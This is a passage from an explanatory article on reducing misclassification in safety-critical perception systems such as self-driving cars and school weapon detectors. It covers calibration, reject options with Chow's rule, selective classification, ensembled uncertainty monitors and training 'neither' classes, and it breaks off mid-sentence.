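# Reducing misclassification in safety-critical perception: reject classes, anomaly checks, ensembles, sensor fusion and multiple images

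## Wrong labels in safety systems: kinds, costs and measures

Safety-critical perception is the use of software to interpret signals from cameras, radar and other sensors in systems whose mistakes can injure people. Self-driving cars, surgical robots and the weapon detectors that some schools run on their security cameras all depend on it. Most of these systems use a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. A misclassification is a wrong label for what is in front of the sensor, such as "plastic bag" for a pedestrian or "gun" for a bag of crisps.

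Developers cannot rule out such errors before a system goes into service. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons, including that a network has no written specification to check it against and that nobody can test every image it might receive. Engineers therefore add protections that work while the system runs. The system may withhold a label when the classifier's confidence is low, or the classifier may have an extra output for objects outside its classes. A second network can check whether an input resembles the training data, and several networks can vote on the label. The system can also combine data from different sensors or from several images of the same object. How much these protections help depends on the kind of error and its consequences.

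### From pixels to a label

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. *Mitigating Risk in Neural Network Classifiers*, by Alpizar Santana, Calinescu and Paterson, describes the network as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The weights start random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the true labels.

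The last layer yields one score z for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2 for "bag" and 0 for "pedestrian" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The system reports the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Because the probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes in the list, an object that belongs to none of them still receives a label, sometimes with high confidence. A label with a confidence of 0.88 is not necessarily right 88% of the time. A classifier is called calibrated if its confidence does match how often it is right. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) points out that modern networks tend to be overconfident.

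Perception includes detection and tracking as well as classification. Detection establishes that an object is present and where it is. Tracking links detections from successive moments into one object with a heading and a speed, from which the system predicts a path. A fault in one of these tasks can spread to the others, as it did in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian. The available labels were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". The system labelled her a vehicle, then "other", switched between the two several times, and settled on bicycle only after another period of "other".

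Each change of label also erased her tracking history. The software then treated her as stationary or assumed that she would move along the neighbouring lane like a vehicle, and it did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. With a steady "pedestrian" label, it might have predicted the crossing from her observed movement. The design also delayed emergency braking for one second, and the safety operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, so the label was not the sole cause.

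### Four sources of error

In the Tempe crash, the system confused one known class with another, since "pedestrian" was on its list and it chose something else. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) uses almost the same scene as an example. A classifier sees a person walking a bicycle and gives cyclist 0.55, pedestrian 0.40 and car 0.05. The top label is wrong and the right one is a close second, but a system that passes on only the top label discards the scores that could warn of the error.

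An object of no known class poses a different problem because every answer the classifier can give is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road, presented to a network trained on street scenes with no class for dogs. An incident in October 2025 was probably of this type. Armed police handcuffed a student at a Maryland high school after an AI weapon detector flagged his empty crisps bag as a possible firearm (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). The cause is disputed. The Banner reports that the state's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, while the manufacturer blamed the lighting on the bag and other faults in the image.

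If the manufacturer is right, the incident is partly a case of degraded images, in which the object is familiar but fog, glare, darkness or dirt on the lens has spoiled the picture. The clearest current example involves Tesla's driver-assistance software, FSD, which is meant to detect when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, linked failures of this function to nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis. It was still requesting data from Tesla in July 2026 (NHTSA, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

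The last source is an input that someone has designed to deceive the classifier. Sämann and colleagues mention stickers, placed on objects or on the camera lens, that look harmless to people but completely change a network's prediction. A defence that stops attackers who don't know about it may fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence as well as the classifier and designs the input to defeat both. A success rate therefore means little unless the experimenters state whether the attacker was adaptive.

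No single measure handles all four sources equally well. A check for unfamiliar inputs will not flag an ordinary-looking pedestrian who gets the wrong label. A second sensor of a different type may help in fog, but it does not add the missing class for the dog. Ferreira and colleagues think deceptive inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, and they want developers to test a monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies. The sources can also overlap. In their example, a pedestrian detector trained in summer has to recognise people in winter coats, who belong to a known class but have an unfamiliar appearance.

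### Why accuracy is the wrong target

Suppose a car's camera detects an object ahead that is either a pedestrian or a plastic bag. The car can continue, slow down or brake hard. The costs below are invented for illustration and are in arbitrary units.

| Action | Cost if it is a pedestrian | Cost if it is a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1000 | 0 |
| Slow down | 5 | 1 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 10 |

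Suppose the car meets 1,000 such objects, of which 10 are pedestrians, and brakes hard for every "pedestrian" label and continues for every "bag". A classifier that calls everything a bag is right 99% of the time, but its ten errors cost 10,000. Another classifier finds all ten pedestrians but also mistakes 50 bags for people. Its accuracy is only 95%, but its errors cost 500. Slowing down for every object, without a classifier, would cost 1,040, about a tenth of what the 99% classifier's errors cost. The ranking of the two classifiers depends little on the exact costs, because the 99% classifier would do better only if hitting a pedestrian cost less than 50, the same as five needless hard stops.

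The same holds for a single object. If a calibrated classifier gives "bag" a probability of 0.95 and "pedestrian" 0.05, the object is probably a bag, but continuing has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1000 = 50, compared with 9.5 for hard braking and 1.2 for slowing down. Slowing down has the lowest expected cost, even though it would not be the best action if the object were known to be a bag or known to be a pedestrian. The same arithmetic gives a rule for when to withhold the label.

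False alarms can still do harm. Uber held back emergency braking in its test cars because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. In Maryland, safety staff cancelled the crisps alert within about two minutes, but the principal didn't know this and reported it 11 minutes later to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025).

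Alpizar Santana and colleagues build these considerations into a risk rating for every pair of true and predicted class, which combines how often the true class occurs, how often the network makes that particular mistake and how much harm it does. They tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary networks averaged 0.790 on F1, a common summary of classification quality, with a residual risk of 5.17. Networks trained with extra penalties, each aimed at one dangerous confusion, averaged a slightly better F1 of 0.795 but a slightly worse risk of 5.45. A developer who looked only at F1 would have picked the riskier group, although the differences are small and the risk ratings are the experimenters' own.

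### Measures of error

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses, here the share of pedestrians it labels as bags. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, here the share of bags it labels as pedestrians. The 95% classifier above has a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 50/990, or about 5%. Because bags far outnumber pedestrians in the example, five out of six of the classifier's "pedestrian" labels are still false.

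Both rates depend on where the designer sets the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 on the pedestrian probability, the system misses fewer people but labels more bags as pedestrians than with a threshold of 0.5. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) against the false positive rate. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. It does not reflect how harmful each kind of error is, and it gives weight to thresholds that no safety engineer would use.

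The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate is measured at a single threshold, where 95% of positives pass. In research on out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the training data, the "positives" are usually the familiar inputs, so the figure is the share of unfamiliar inputs the system accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Some papers reverse the roles, so the definition should accompany the number. Ferreira and colleagues object to scoring monitors on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, because unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They would instead score a monitor on whether it catches wrong predictions.

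Systems that can withhold a label need two more measures. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive a label, and selective risk is the error rate, or average cost, among those inputs. Suppose a classifier makes 30 errors in 1,000 images, and a reject option withholds 100 of its labels, 21 of them wrong. Coverage is then 90%, and selective risk falls from 3% to 1%. The other 79 withheld labels were correct, so they count as false rejections.

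### How rare a miss would have to be

None of these measures has a value that counts as safe. According to *The missing link* (2022), safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough, set targets for the whole vehicle but lack an argument connecting these targets to requirements on perception. Lala (2021) offers a rough connection in *Autonomous Vehicles*. His slides, date-stamped January 2022, come from a project of IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group on dependable computing, and also include the question of whether an object is a plastic bag or a human being.

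Lala starts from 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving in the United States, or one death in about 1.8 million hours. He assumes 10 safety-critical decisions an hour in easy conditions and 100 in city traffic, darkness or bad weather. Dividing the death rate by these numbers gives limits of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ missed detections per decision, or one miss in 18 million and 180 million decisions. He says a false negative rate of 0.1% to 0.01% is considered excellent in machine learning, but this is 1,800 to 180,000 times too high. A pedestrian detector with a 95% true positive rate would miss 5% of pedestrians, which is about a million times the limit for easy conditions.

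The division works only if every miss kills. Written out in full, the relation is:

deaths per hour = decisions per hour × misses per decision × deaths per miss

The last term must be lower than the 1 that Lala in effect assumes, because not every network error becomes a vehicle failure, as Sämann and colleagues stress. The car may slow for another reason, or the person may not be near its path. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, criticise the usual detection scores for counting all objects as equally relevant when safety depends on those on a collision course. If one miss in 100 causes a death, the limits rise to 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, which are still 18 and 180 times stricter than a rate of 0.01%.

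By calling his result a false negative rate, Lala implicitly assumes that every critical decision involves a person. He divides by the number of decisions, but a false negative rate divides by the number of people actually present. If only one critical decision in 100 involves a person, the limits rise a hundredfold again, and the limit in easy conditions becomes 0.055%, inside the range that Lala calls excellent. Both values of one in 100 are guesses, and the size of the gap depends on quantities that the slides do not estimate.

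Other corrections work in the opposite direction. Lala suspects that drivers in hard conditions make a critical decision every few seconds. He also notes that if failed perception causes only some of today's deaths, machines must meet a correspondingly higher standard.

A camera delivers many images during one decision, and a miss in one image may do no harm if the next is right. In simulations by Dauwels (2023), two detection patterns that both found the object half the time carried very different risks, and the longest unbroken run of misses mattered more than the overall rate. In Tempe, the wrong labels lasted from first detection to impact. Benchmarks usually report a false negative rate per image, which cannot be compared directly with Lala's limit per decision without knowing how the misses cluster in time.

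## Refusing to decide when the answer is uncertain

A reject option lets a classifier withhold its label when a score, usually its confidence, crosses a threshold. In the bag example, the car uses this option by slowing down instead of treating the object as a pedestrian or ignoring it as a bag. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a designer can calculate the threshold from how bad errors and rejections would be.

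### Chow's rule

In the simplest case a correct label costs nothing, every error costs 1 and every rejection costs d. Choosing class i then has an expected cost of 1 − pᵢ, the probability that the label is wrong. The cheapest label is the one with the highest probability, p_max. Rejecting costs d whatever the object is, so the system should reject when

1 − p_max > d, or equivalently p_max < 1 − d.

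This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition and published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. No other rule based on the same probabilities has a lower expected loss, because this one picks the option with the lowest expected loss for every input. With d = 0.1, the system rejects every label whose confidence is under 0.9, including the 0.88 "bag" from the softmax example. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so rejecting never reduces the expected loss if the loss from a rejection is at least half the loss from an error.

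### Thresholds from unequal costs

Chow's rule treats all errors alike, but hitting a pedestrian is far worse than braking for a bag. Let p be the probability that the object is a pedestrian. The invented costs from the bag example give these expected costs:

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1000p | p is below 1/996 (about 0.1%) |
| Slow down | 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p | p is between 1/996 and 9/14 |
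| Brake hard | 10(1 − p) | p is above 9/14 (about 64%) |

Continuing has a lower expected loss than slowing down when 1000p < 1 + 4p, which gives p < 1/996. Slowing down has a lower expected loss than hard braking when 1 + 4p < 10 − 10p, which gives p < 9/14. The car should therefore continue only if the probability of a bag is above about 99.9%, but brake hard if the probability of a pedestrian is above about 64%. Because just 1% of the objects in the example are pedestrians, the image only has to lower the odds of a pedestrian about tenfold to reach the 99.9% threshold.

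A single confidence threshold doesn't account for how serious each error would be. With a threshold of 0.9, the car accepts the label "bag" for an object that has an 8% chance of being a pedestrian. The expected loss is then 80 for continuing and 1.32 for slowing down.

The thresholds also depend on pedestrians being as common on the road as the probabilities imply. Suppose the classifier gives an object a pedestrian probability of 0.0009, so the car continues. Near a school, where pedestrians might be ten times as common relative to bags, the probability for the same image should be about 0.009, well inside the range for slowing down. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) lists this kind of change in class frequencies, called label shift, among the settings in which confidence can mislead.

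### Are the probabilities accurate?

The argument for rejecting uncertain labels has three premises, any one of which can be false while the other two are true. The probabilities must be accurate, errors must tend to have lower confidence than correct labels, and a rejection must do much less harm than the error it prevents.

The first premise requires a calibrated classifier. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. *ShiftGuard* (2026) explains that it is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Suppose a classifier gives 100 labels a confidence of 0.9 and 80 are right, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.6 and 60 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05.

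A small error in the predicted probability can matter a great deal near the threshold for continuing. Suppose the classifier gives each object in a group a pedestrian probability of 0.0005, but one in 200 is a pedestrian. The car continues, at a true expected cost of 5 per object, when slowing down would have cost about 1.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 2, scores of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Developers choose T using labelled images held out from training. Scaling does not change how inputs rank by confidence when there are two classes, though it can change the ranking somewhat when there are more. It can therefore correct a threshold calculated from costs, but it does little to separate wrong labels from right ones.

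Temperature scaling can also fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite pictures with simulated cloud, fitting T on clear pictures as developers normally do. At the middle of five cloud levels, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average calibration error of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. An output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear pictures. These numbers may not apply to cars, because satellite images differ greatly from street scenes and the experimenters trained only the last layer of each classifier. But the cause is more general, because a correction fitted on clear images contains no information about cloudy ones.

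Calibration alone does not make rejection useful, either. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a classifier can be calibrated by predicting the base rate for every input. In the bag example, it would give all 1,000 objects a 1% probability of being a pedestrian. The car would slow down for every one, as it would without a classifier.

### Why confident errors get through

A confidence threshold can't separate a wrong label at 0.99 from a correct label at 0.99. A threshold high enough to reject both also rejects every correct label with lower confidence.

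A neural network can confidently misclassify unfamiliar objects. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, quote a finding that many neural networks are almost always highly confident about inputs far from their training data. These networks compute a score for each class, and the scores change linearly across large regions of possible inputs. Far from the training data, the gaps between scores can keep growing, and softmax turns large gaps into a probability close to 1 for the highest-scoring class.

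Poor images of familiar objects can have the same effect. In the satellite experiments, withholding the least confident 10% of labels improved accuracy on clear pictures, but the improvement shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened. Under the heaviest cloud, the networks still labelled almost every picture, although average accuracy fell to 15%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports the same trend in artificially corrupted photographs and in cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The more the images changed, the further the classifiers fell short of an ideal reject option.

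### Setting the threshold from measured errors

A designer who distrusts the probabilities can set the threshold by counting errors on labelled images. In this approach, called selective classification, one function produces the label, a second produces a score, and the system gives the label only if the score reaches a threshold τ. Each value of τ yields one coverage and one selective risk, and plotting these pairs gives the risk-coverage curve. According to *ShiftGuard*, El-Yaniv and Wiener provided the theory in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep networks in 2017, with softmax confidence as the score.

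The earlier classifier, with 30 errors in 1,000 images, gives two points on such a curve, 3% risk at full coverage and 1% at 90%. If it withholds another 100 labels and five of them are wrong, the third point is 0.5% risk at 80% coverage. Withholding labels at random would leave the risk at about 3% at any coverage. If the score separated errors from correct labels perfectly, the classifier would withhold only the 30 errors and reach zero risk at 97% coverage.

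A low error count in a test may be luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed an algorithm that uses a binomial confidence interval to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on selective risk. The guarantee requires a lot of data. If the threshold is fixed in advance and n accepted labels contain no errors, the risk is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 error-free labels, and showing that it meets Lala's limit for easy driving conditions, 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ per decision, would take about 54 million.

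The guarantee also holds only for inputs like those in the test set. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) therefore recommends a large set of held-out images, conservative statistical bounds, and tests that detect when incoming images start to differ from the training data.

A classifier can meet a limit on average risk and still make the errors that matter most. The classifier that calls every object a bag would meet a 1% limit at full coverage while missing every pedestrian. A safety engineer would need to weight errors by severity or set a separate limit for missed pedestrians.

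### Is there a better score than softmax?

Confidence is useful for rejection only if wrong labels tend to get lower scores than correct ones. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested how well different scores meet this condition in the FD-Shifts benchmark. They trained two types of network on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers, and tested them on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and objects of unknown classes.

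The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages selective risk over all thresholds, so lower values are better. None of the more elaborate methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. Softmax confidence, sometimes averaged over 50 runs with random units switched off, was the best or nearly the best score on every test except those with unknown classes.

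Another score, feature distance, measures how far the network's internal description of an image lies from the typical description of each class, allowing for how much the class varies. The table compares it with softmax for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The values are AURC multiplied by 1,000, so 14.2 means an average selective risk of 1.42%.

| Test images | Softmax | Feature distance |
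|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of image | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| New varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
| Unknown classes from a similar collection, CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
| Unknown classes from another photo collection, TinyImagenet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

Feature distance did better on two of the three tests with unknown classes and worse on all the other tests. With a network trained on house numbers, it did better on every unknown class that Jaeger and colleagues tried, but again worse on familiar images.

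Researchers were earlier enthusiastic about elaborate scores partly because of how they measured them. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to predict whether a label is right, had beaten averaged softmax on AUROC, which measures only how well a score separates errors from correct labels. AUROC therefore left out the accuracy that the classifier itself gained from having units randomly switched off. On familiar images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged softmax had the lower AURC, which means that fewer errors got through overall.

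Computers usually store softmax probabilities as 32-bit numbers. A highly confident network produces many that round to exactly 1, so the system can no longer rank them. Storing them as 64-bit numbers is an easy fix, and it lowered the AURC from 3.48 to 0.95 for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. A new score may therefore seem to outperform 32-bit softmax when the difference comes from rounding.

Later work gives no clear reason to abandon softmax. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate alternatives rarely detect errors better than softmax, and cites a comparison on medical images in which no score was best in every setting. *ShiftGuard* notes that results depend on the classifier and the score. A developer would have to test the candidate scores, including softmax, on the actual system.

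### Unknown objects and known confusions

Feature distance gives mixed results because of what it measures. For example, a network might describe each object by one number. Bags and pedestrians are equally common, with bags clustering around 0 and pedestrians around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Object | Position | Softmax confidence | Distance from nearest centre |
|---|---|---|---|
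| Shape halfway between the classes | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Unusual but unmistakable bag | −3 | almost 1 | 3 |
| Object of an unknown class | 12 | almost 1 | 8 |

A system that rejects anything more than 2.5 from the nearest centre catches the unknown object. It also rejects the unusual bag, which the classifier labelled correctly, and accepts the halfway shape, whose label is no more likely to be right than wrong. A system that rejects any classification with confidence under 0.9 catches the halfway shape and accepts the bag, but it also accepts the unknown object as a pedestrian.

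Softmax scores compare the classes with one another, so they are sensitive to ambiguity between them. Distance scores measure whether an object resembles the training data, so they may miss an ordinary-looking pedestrian whom the network confuses with a bag. Rejecting an object whenever either score crosses its threshold would catch both problems, but it would also produce the false rejections of both scores. A classifier can also learn a reject label from examples, which avoids choosing a score by hand.

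### Combining several scores

*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) introduced SPROUT, a program that uses a second classifier, the adjudicator, to combine several measures of uncertainty. SPROUT computes up to nine measures for each input. Some use the main classifier's own probabilities. Others check whether different classifiers agree with the label, whether similar training examples receive the same label, or how well an autoencoder can reproduce the input. The adjudicator learns from past cases which combinations of values tend to accompany errors, and SPROUT withholds the label when the adjudicator predicts an error. SPROUT doesn't need access to the main classifier's internals, so a company could use it with another supplier's product.

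The 2023 experiments used 33 public datasets and eight types of classifier. Only two of the datasets contained images, and most of the rest were tables of measurements from computer networks, biometric sensors and hardware. The adjudicator was trained on 29 datasets and tested on the other four. In the 2026 journal version, Khokhar and colleagues added an adjudicator for images, which they tested with six neural networks and four photograph collections, training it on three collections at a time and testing it on the fourth.

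The table gives errors before and after, and correct outputs lost, as shares of all inputs. It gives errors caught as a share of the classifier's original errors. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier and data | Errors before | Errors after | Errors caught | Correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, network traffic (SDN20) | 22.6% | 0% | 100% | about 0.01% |
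| Decision tree, network traffic (UNSW) | 14.8% | 7.4% | 50% | 5.0% |
| AlexNet, food photographs | 16.7% | 3.3% | 80% | not stated |

The first row is the best case that Zoppi and colleagues highlight, and the decision tree is one of the weaker ones. SPROUT still gave a label for 87.6% of the decision tree's inputs, and about one in 12 of those labels was wrong. Results on images varied just as much, with SPROUT catching nearly all errors on CIFAR-10 but only a small share on photographs of flowers and facial expressions. A developer therefore cannot assume that an adjudicator trained on other data will work on a new task.

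Among the image measures, agreement with other networks had the most influence on the adjudicator, with a weight of 0.48 out of 1. Softmax confidence came second at 0.18, and the autoencoder last at 0.09. Running the extra networks takes a lot of computation, and SPROUT made image classification take about five times as long, which may be too slow for a car.

Both papers compare SPROUT with a classifier that never rejects. Neither reports how many errors a plain softmax threshold would have caught at the same coverage. Given the FD-Shifts results, this is a serious omission, because some of the benefit may come from rejecting at all rather than from SPROUT's extra measures.

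*SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato, 2024) describes a simpler detector that uses a form of feature distance. It records the internal values that a network produces for correctly classified training images of each class, and flags a new image whose values lie too far from those of its predicted class. The network misclassified 196 of 10,000 handwritten digits. The detector flagged 60% of the errors (117) and 5.4% of the correct labels (526). Withholding all the flagged labels would have lowered the selective risk from 1.96% to 0.84%, but more than four in five of the withheld labels would have been correct.

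SafetyCage did about as well as random guessing on a CIFAR-10 network that was right only 49% of the time, because the network's internal values for right and wrong labels overlapped. This kind of distance check offers little help when the classifier is poor, which is when a system most needs protection.

### What a rejection costs

In the bag example, rejection works well because slowing down carries a low penalty. If the penalty for slowing for a bag were 10 instead of 1, the same as for braking hard, slowing down would never be the best action. The penalty depends on the fallback and on how much time is left. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that an occasional rejection is acceptable when a car reads a traffic light, provided that the car recognises the light early enough to react. An aircraft cannot simply stop in flight when its software does not return a label.

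The number of rejections matters as much as the consequences of each one. In its best result on network traffic, SPROUT withheld 22.6% of all labels, and almost all of the withheld labels were wrong. The classifier made so many errors that no reject option could have caught them with many fewer rejections, so even a system with better rejection needs an accurate classifier.

A system can sometimes keep part of an uncertain label instead of discarding all of it. Salay and Czarnecki propose passing on the smallest set of classes whose combined probability reaches a chosen level. For the person walking a bicycle, with cyclist at 0.55 and pedestrian at 0.40, the set at the 95% level contains both. If the probabilities are calibrated, an action that is safe for both classes will be safe at least 95% of the time. They acknowledge that such an action may not exist.

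The level also has to reflect how bad each kind of error is. At 95%, an object with a 5% chance of being a pedestrian yields a set containing only "bag", so the car would continue even though slowing down has a much lower expected loss. To match the threshold of 1/996, the level would have to be about 99.9%.

### Rejecting deliberate deception

Ferreira and colleagues define an adversarial input as one that someone has altered to make a model fail with high confidence. A confidence threshold offers little protection against such an input. Florian Tramèr showed in 2022, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that detecting the alteration is not much easier than labelling the altered image correctly, if the amount of computation does not matter.

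Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most a distance ε. Suppose also that a classifier with a reject option labels the original image correctly, and that for every altered version within ε it either gives the right label or rejects. It is then possible to build a second classifier that never rejects and is right about every version within ε/2:

1. The second classifier receives an image that lies within ε/2 of the original.
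2. It searches all images within ε/2 of the one it received until it finds one that the first classifier does not reject. The search must succeed, because the original is among them.
3. It gives the label of the image it found. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so a label that the first classifier did not withhold must be right.

If the first classifier meets these conditions for 90% of images, the second is right for at least 90%. The "nearly" in the title refers to the halved distance. The proof assumes that the reject option withstands every alteration within ε, including those an adaptive attacker would choose, and that the distance measure obeys the triangle inequality used in step 3. The proof does not cover a large sticker or a strange object that changes the image by more than ε.

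The search in step 2 is far too large to run on real images, so the proof does not provide a usable classifier or rule out a fast detector where no fast classifier exists. It is still useful for checking claims about detectors. If a developer reports reliable detection at a distance ε, and no known classifier withstands attacks at even half that distance, the claim implies a major advance in classification too. More likely, the test attacks were too weak.

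## Training a "neither" class

A classifier can also learn from examples when to reject. The developer adds one class to the K classes of interest and trains it on outliers, images that belong to none of those K classes. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the outliers might show furniture, cars and landscapes. When the extra class has the highest probability, the system withholds the label. Researchers call this extra class a reject, background, garbage or dustbin class.

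The extra output allows the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" to both be close to zero for an orange. Unlike a confidence threshold, which a developer can add to a finished classifier without outliers, a "neither" class needs outliers and more training. However, it can reject an orange that the original network would have called a cat with a confidence of 0.99.

Object detectors have a background class that is similar to "neither". *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) explains that most detectors propose regions of the image and then classify each one, using the background class for regions that hold nothing of interest. The detector discards those regions. In a safety system, "neither" should instead mean that an object is present but its class is unknown.

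*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) describes Outlier Exposure, a method that trains a network on outliers without adding a class. The network learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives an outlier, so an ordinary confidence threshold can reject the image.

### Two loss functions

For a familiar image, both methods use the standard loss −log p_y, where y is the true class. They differ in the loss for an outlier:

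"Neither" class: −log p_(K+1)

Outlier Exposure: −(1/K) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K)

The "neither" loss falls towards zero as the probability of the extra class approaches 1. The Outlier Exposure loss is lowest when each of the K known classes has a probability of 1/K. Hendrycks and colleagues multiply the Outlier Exposure loss by a weight, 0.5 in their image experiments, so that it does not outweigh the ordinary training loss.

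Suppose a cat-dog network receives an orange as a training outlier and initially scores it 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If the network also has a "neither" class, that class's score starts at 0 and training raises it to 5, while the other two scores are held fixed here for simplicity. Outlier Exposure instead trains the network to give "cat" and "dog" equal scores.

| Method | Cat | Dog | Neither | Loss |
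|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Neither" class, before | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.24 |
| "Neither" class, after | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Outlier Exposure, before | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | 1.13 |
| Outlier Exposure, after | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 0.69 |

After training, the first network rejects the orange outright. The second can still output only "cat" or "dog", so it rejects the orange only if the developer also sets a threshold above 0.5.

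### How the two methods are related

The methods look different, but Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that they estimate the same two quantities. Let q be the probability that an image is of a familiar kind. Let m be the probability of the likeliest known class, assuming that the image is familiar. A network that had learned its training data perfectly would give these scores:

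- 1 minus the "neither" probability equals q.
- The highest known-class probability, in a network with a "neither" class, equals q × m.
- The confidence after Outlier Exposure equals q × m + (1 − q)/K.

Two hypothetical images show how one score can be high while the other is low. The first is almost certainly a pet, but it is about equally likely to be a cat or a dog (q = 0.95, m = 0.55). The second may well be an outlier, but if it is a pet, it is almost certainly a cat (q = 0.55, m = 0.98).

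| Score | Unclear pet | Possible outlier |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| q × m | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| q × m + (1 − q)/2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

If any label on an outlier counts as an error, the probability that the label is right is q × m, the quantity Chow's rule uses. The two labels are about equally risky. A system that used only the "neither" output would accept the unclear pet, and Outlier Exposure makes the possible outlier look safer than it is. Outlier Exposure's distortion shrinks as the number of classes, K, grows, because the extra term is divided by K. Bitterwolf and colleagues also recommend q × m as the safest choice when the developer doesn't know what outliers to expect. Label shift affects q too, if outliers are more or less common in service than in training.

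In the experiments, all the methods that used outliers in training performed similarly overall. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, 61% of outliers passed a plain softmax threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Training with either Outlier Exposure or a "neither" class reduced this to between 19% and 20%.

### Can anyone sample "everything else"?

The main objection to these methods is that nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the known classes. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the number of unknown classes is infinite, while any training set covers only a few. Training on those few does not directly constrain the network's response to the rest, so a network that rejects every chair and car in its training set may still classify an orange as one of the known classes.

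A "neither" class has to group things like chairs and oranges under one output, even though they may have nothing in common except that they are not pets. Dhamija and colleagues consider this a weakness of the design. Ordinary classes, such as dogs, also have far more members than any training set, but dogs resemble one another, so classifiers can recognise dogs they have never seen.

The method can fail, as the objection shows, but whether it does depends partly on how close the new object is to a known class. An orange is a far outlier for a cat-dog classifier because it shares few features with either animal. A phone held like a gun is a near outlier for a weapon detector because it has a similar size and colour, and the hand around it may have the same pose. If the training outliers were mugs on tables and parked cars, the network could have learned that any dark object in an outstretched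 hand is a gun, and nothing in training would have corrected that.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the difference with networks trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes and on outliers from OpenImages, a large and varied photo collection. The table gives the percentage of test outliers that the system accepted when it was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images (the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate).

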